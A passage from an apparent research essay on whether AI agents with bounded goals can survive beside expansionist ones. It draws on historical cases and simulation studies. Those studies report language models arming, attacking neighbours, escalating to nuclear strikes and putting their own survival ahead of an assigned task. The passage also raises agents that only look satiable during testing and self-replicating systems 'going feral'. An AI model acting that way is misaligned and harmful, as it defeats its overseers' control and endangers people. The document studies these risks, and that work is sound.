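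Buyers may well want satiable agents for many purposes. A company that asks an agent to fix a bug doesn't want it to keep buying computing power after the bug is gone. But an investment firm or an army might prefer an agent that always looks for further gains, just as breeders don't always choose the gentlest animals. The comparison with domestication shows that selection need not favor expansionists, but it doesn't show what developers will choose. Developers can also mistakenly select agents that only look satiable during testing.

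Boudry and Friederich set aside instrumental convergence, which would start the growth phase. A perfectly domesticated agent with a limited goal might still expand if its neighbors threatened it, unless obedience to its owners also held it back.

They also agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems could compete in a truly Darwinian way and become a grave danger if they "go feral", reproducing on their own without human supervision. Self-replicating probes spreading between galaxies would meet this description unless they remained under reliable control. Domestication is therefore less reassuring about agents that follow Shulman's plan to the end and spread to the edge of the reachable universe. A satiable agent has a better chance of keeping its limits if it grows only a little and stays close to the developers who select it and want it to stop.

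## Evidence from history and from simulated AI agents

Nobody has yet watched AI agents with bounded goals compete with expansionist ones for resources over a long period. The closest evidence comes from human societies that lived beside growing neighbors and from games in which language models play nations or foragers.

### Foragers and farmers

The spread of farming is probably the best historical case of displacement. Farming yields more food per area than foraging, so farmers could live more densely. Assadi argues that they tended to win when their growing populations fought foragers over land. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died out or took up farming, much as the threatened tribes do in Schmookler's parable. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, so most people would probably not have chosen this outcome. Farmers didn't need to want conquest,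 since having more surviving children was enough for farming to spread.

Foragers differed from most of the satiable agents imagined so far because they needed a lot of land that was worth more to someone else. Suppose a valley can feed 50 foragers or 1,000 farmers. Farmers who take it then gain 20 times what the foragers get from it. A rival would gain much less by displacing an agent that guards one disk. But an agent that runs a power plant could be in the foragers' position if its rival can do far more with the same energy.

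The foragers of the Andaman Islands were safe as long as farmers couldn't reach them. Britain founded a penal colony there in 1858, and new diseases killed most people in the groups that had contact with the settlers. The people of North Sentinel Island still live by hunting and gathering. Their bows would do little against a determined invader, but Indian law forbids outsiders to approach. Distance once protected them, and the restraint of a far stronger neighbor protects them now, without their having grown at any point.

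### States that died and states that survived

Charles Tilly (1975), in *The Formation of National States in Western Europe*, estimated that the number of independent states in Europe fell from about 500 in 1500 to about 25 in 1900. If the rate of decline had been constant, each state would have had about a 0.75% chance of disappearing in any given year.

States lost their independence through conquest, treaties and royal marriages. Prussia annexed Hanover by force in 1866, but Bavaria joined the German Empire by treaty a few years later and kept its king and many of its own laws. The fall in the number of independent states therefore overstates how many groups lost what they cared about, although it shows how hard it was to stay small and separate.

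Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) examines which states disappeared and why. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Of the roughly 200 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000, about a third died, most of them violently. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most vulnerable. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer, so each has a reason to take it first.

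A satiable agent may not be safe just because its expansionist neighbor has other enemies. Those enemies may make the neighbor reluctant to send its whole force away from home, but they also give it more reason to seize the agent's holdings. A holding worth 100 units in itself might be worth 1,000 to a neighbor that wants to keep it from an enemy. The agent would be better off if those enemies were on the neighbor's far side than if it sat between them and the neighbor.

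Violent state death became rare after 1945. Fazal attributes this largely to a norm against conquest that the United States supported. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, for example, an American-led coalition drove it out the following year. Costa Rica has survived without an army since the late 1940s. Iceland has no army either, though it belongs to NATO. Neither has had to grow in step with the great powers, whose weapons have become far more destructive since the 1940s.

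These countries are good evidence that a small party doesn't always have to arm as its neighbors grow, but not that it is safe on its own. Other causes, including nuclear weapons and the difficulty of profiting from a hostile population, may also have helped protect them. An AI agent couldn't count on any of these. The norm also doesn't protect everything a state has, as Russia showed when it annexed Crimea in 2014.

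Fazal also argues that powerful states now tend to replace a weaker state's government where they might once have annexed its territory. The equivalent for an AI agent would be losing its goal, which would be a complete failure even if it kept all its computers.

North Korea has survived without matching South Korea's wealth. According to Assadi, its economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. This fits the idea that a weak party can deter an attack by threatening severe damage in return. But North Korea did arm heavily, and its weapons alarm its neighbors.

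### Critics of the parable

Schmookler's theory drew objections soon after it appeared. *Debate in the Earth First! Journal about ‘The Parable of the Tribes’* (Davis, Schmookler and Manes, 1985) is a series of reviews and replies about it. John Davis admired the book but thought biologists might say it underrated cooperation in evolution. He also complained that it explained how humanity got into its plight but not how to escape.

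Schmookler answered that competition in nature takes place within an order that keeps the whole system alive, whereas nothing regulates the struggle between civilized societies. He thought the way out was to create an order that could restrain power, even if nobody yet knew how to do so. Davis said this dispelled most of his doubts. Christoph Manes, an anarchist, wanted to abandon centralized power and the technology that goes with it. Schmookler replied that people had already lived without states, and that going back would only start the same process again.

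That is a strong reply to Manes, but the objection about cooperation deserves a fuller answer than Schmookler gave. Human societies also cooperate with each other, and the record since 1945 suggests they can sometimes restrain conquest without a world government.

A more damaging charge is that the theory fits the historical record only after the fact. Schmookler counts every fate of a threatened tribe as a victory for power. Because his theory gives no rate of displacement, he can also say that a surviving peaceful tribe's time hasn't come yet, which makes the theory very hard to refute.

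Fazal's method is better in this respect because she compares the states that survived with those that died. She concludes that geography and changing norms mattered a great deal, which would be surprising if selection for power explained nearly everything. A fair test of the parable would be to choose measures of power and aggression in advance, and then use them to predict which societies would survive the next hundred years.

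### Simulated nations that arm themselves

Unlike historians, researchers who experiment with language models can control the conditions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment, using models that are now several generations old. In each run, eight fictional nations, all played by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose among 27 actions, from peace talks and disarmament to nuclear attack. Some runs began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no incident. The study covered GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without safety training, with ten runs for each model and starting point.

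Average military capacity rose for every model from every starting point, including the neutral one. The models could have disarmed, which would have improved a nation's political stability and its influence abroad. Nuclear attacks were rare, and most came from the version of GPT-4 without safety training, whose output gave a desire for world peace as the reason for one of them.

The nations were roughly a mix of bounded and expansionist agents. Orange wanted to expand to its historic borders by any available means, while Yellow believed in peaceful coexistence. In one run, after Orange attacked Purple, GPT-4, playing Green, increased Green's military capacity and sought an alliance with Blue, saying that Green had to avoid becoming a target. This closely resembles defensive accumulation combined with an attempt to form a coalition.

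There are two reasons for doubt. The published figures for military capacity are averages over all eight nations, so they can't show whether the peaceful nations armed because of the aggressive ones. The models also took a fairly similar mix of actions whichever nation they played, except that Green, Yellow and Pink were rarely as violent as the others. The peaceful nations may have come to resemble their enemies, as Schmookler would predict, or each model may simply have tended to act the same way in every role.

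Another test supports the explanation that the models arm out of habit. Rivera and colleagues removed the nations' goals and reran the neutral scenario with three of the models. Average escalation didn't change significantly, and trends in military capacity and other variables mostly persisted, though GPT-3.5 took fewer violent actions. If nations arm even when no one has been told to expand, their arming is weak evidence of pressure from expansionists. The test isn't conclusive, because the nations kept their histories of conflict, which may have been threatening enough to make them arm.

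### Foragers on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a world closer to the one in the parable. They based it on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. The language model agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid and used energy even when they stood still. They could gather more energy, share it, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbor and take its energy. The instructions described these rules but gave the agents no goal.

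In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models in 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83% of trials. GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared. Adding one sentence that told GPT-4o it was a player in a simulation game cut its attack rate to 17%.

Masumori and Ikegami see genuine survival instincts in these results, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. The paper doesn't state how many trials there were. Every rate is a multiple of one-sixth, so there may have been only six trials for each model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with one prompt and one of six with the other, and a gap at least that large would appear about 8% of the time even if the extra sentence made no difference.

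The agents couldn't build defenses, so the experiment can't show whether they would have built them. Stored energy protected an agent from hunger but not from attack, and made it a more rewarding target. When only reproduction was possible and nobody could attack, some GPT-4o mini agents still saved far more than the 150 units they needed before reproducing, so they must have had a reason other than defense against their neighbors.

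One result does resemble the difference between satiable and expansionist agents. In a world with two rich patches of food, GPT-4.1 mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. But the population had also reached its limit of 60, so the agents that settled may have had nothing left to use their energy for. The two models were also tested in separate populations. Putting them together would have been much more informative, because it could have shown whether the agents that kept exploring stopped the others from settling.

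Another test separates an agent's survival from its goal. Agents had to fetch treasure from the far side of a poison zone and were told that stepping into it would soon kill them. An agent that valued survival only as a means to getting the treasure would have no reason to turn back unless it expected to die on the way. GPT-4o complied in 33% of trials, down from 100% when the path was safe, but GPT-4.1 and two other models complied every time. Real models may therefore protect themselves more or less than their assigned goals require, so predicting their behavior from their goals alone is risky.

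### Fear, threats and concessions

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) studied whether models attack out of fear. In each period, two agents simultaneously chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model. Each played 20 games under each of four conditions, for a total of 320 games.

| Condition | Games that ended in war |
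|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two agents, told that there were ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents, unknown length, public messages | 42.5% |

Wars between two agents who didn't know the length of the game almost always began in the first period. Messages helped even though they weren't binding, which is mildly encouraging for satiable agents that want to reassure each other.

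Adding a third agent may have raised the war rate simply because one more agent could start a war. If each agent attacked independently at a fixed rate, a 65% chance of war between two would imply about 79% among three. The models differed greatly in how aggressive they were, which would make this automatic increase smaller. Their written reasoning also turned more toward preemption with three agents. Some of the increase could therefore come from real fear of attack, but we can't tell how much from the overall war rates.

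Chupilkin calls the game a security dilemma, but its payoffs don't describe agents with bounded goals. The instructions ranked attacking a passive neighbor as the best outcome, above peace. In the stag hunt that Jervis used, everyone likes peace best and attacks only from fear. Chupilkin's experiment also gave agents no way to accumulate arms.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found no sign in simulated nuclear crises that AI models make concessions to a stronger rival, as an agent that could be safe with very little might. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, although the models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats led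 to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

If a satiable agent behaved this way, it might fight over things it didn't need. But the tournament had winners and losers, and the two powers differed mainly in military strengths and leadership style, not in how limited their aims were. Payne also measured how far the models escalated and who won, not how much they accumulated for defense.

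Apparent restraint in one setting did not reliably predict behavior in another. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of those with one, because it became much more aggressive when time was about to run out. A developer who had tested it only in games without deadlines might have thought it harmless.

### What the evidence leaves out

States are imperfect stand-ins for satiable agents, because the people who run them have mixed motives. A government may build an army out of fear, but also to please voters, enrich a supplier or win glory for its leader. A state that seems content may be waiting for a better opportunity. It is therefore hard to find a historical case in which a purely satiable party grew only because its neighbor did.

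Language models raise a different problem because they may be imitating what they have read. Much of that is about war, and less of it is about neighbors who stay at peace. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, and that models may have learned this bias, but they did not test the idea. The effect of one sentence on GPT-4o's behavior makes it plausible, at least for that model, that the setting of a story matters as much as the incentives in it.

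There is little evidence from outside such games. In August 2026 the research organization METR reported that AI agents had jointly attacked an outside company during a test. This shows that a bounded task doesn't rule out intrusion, but it doesn't show that the agents were accumulating anything for defense. Hammond, Chan and colleagues observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact with each other. They call for more open-ended simulations, including simulations of the pressures that select some agents over others, and for studies of how well simulations match real deployments.

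### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test would need some agents with bounded goals and others with expansionist goals, all assigned in advance, in a world where defense is possible. Each bounded agent could start with 100 units of a resource and score a point for every round in which it still had 100, not counting any it had spent on defenses. It would lose a small fraction of a point for each extra unit it gathered, so that growth had a drawback. An expansionist agent's score would rise with every unit it owned. Any agent could gather units from a common pool, build defenses or attack.

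Before the main experiment, each satiable agent should be tested alone with plentiful resources. If it doesn't stop at about 100, the model hasn't adopted the goal, and its later behavior would be weak evidence about satiable agents.

The experimenter would then vary the exchange ratio and the force available to the expansionist. Under the illustrative assumptions used earlier for deterrence by cost, a satiable agent should stop at 56 units of defense if the ratio is 2, and at 333 if it is 0.5, however large its rival becomes. At a ratio of 0.2, it should have to keep growing with its rival or lose its holding. If agents with a ratio of 2 still grew in step with their rival, something other than the resources needed for protection would be driving their growth.

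Comparing different populations would help identify what that was. Satiable agents that know all their neighbors are satiable shouldn't need any defense, so whatever they build would measure habit. If they build more when they can't tell what their neighbors want, the difference would measure the effect of uncertainty. Adding real expansionists would show how much more an actual threat makes them build.

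Researchers should also run each condition in two versions with the same rules, one about weapons and territory and the other about tokens and locks. If the agents armed themselves only in the first version, they would probably be imitating stories about war. Simple programs that calculate the best move could play the same games, to show what the incentives alone would produce.

The experiment would need to be much larger than most so far. It would take about 80 independent runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in how often satiable agents lose their holdings. Later versions could add treaties and tribute, or let developers copy the most successful agents into the next round. Copying would test whether satiable agents can survive selection as well as attack.
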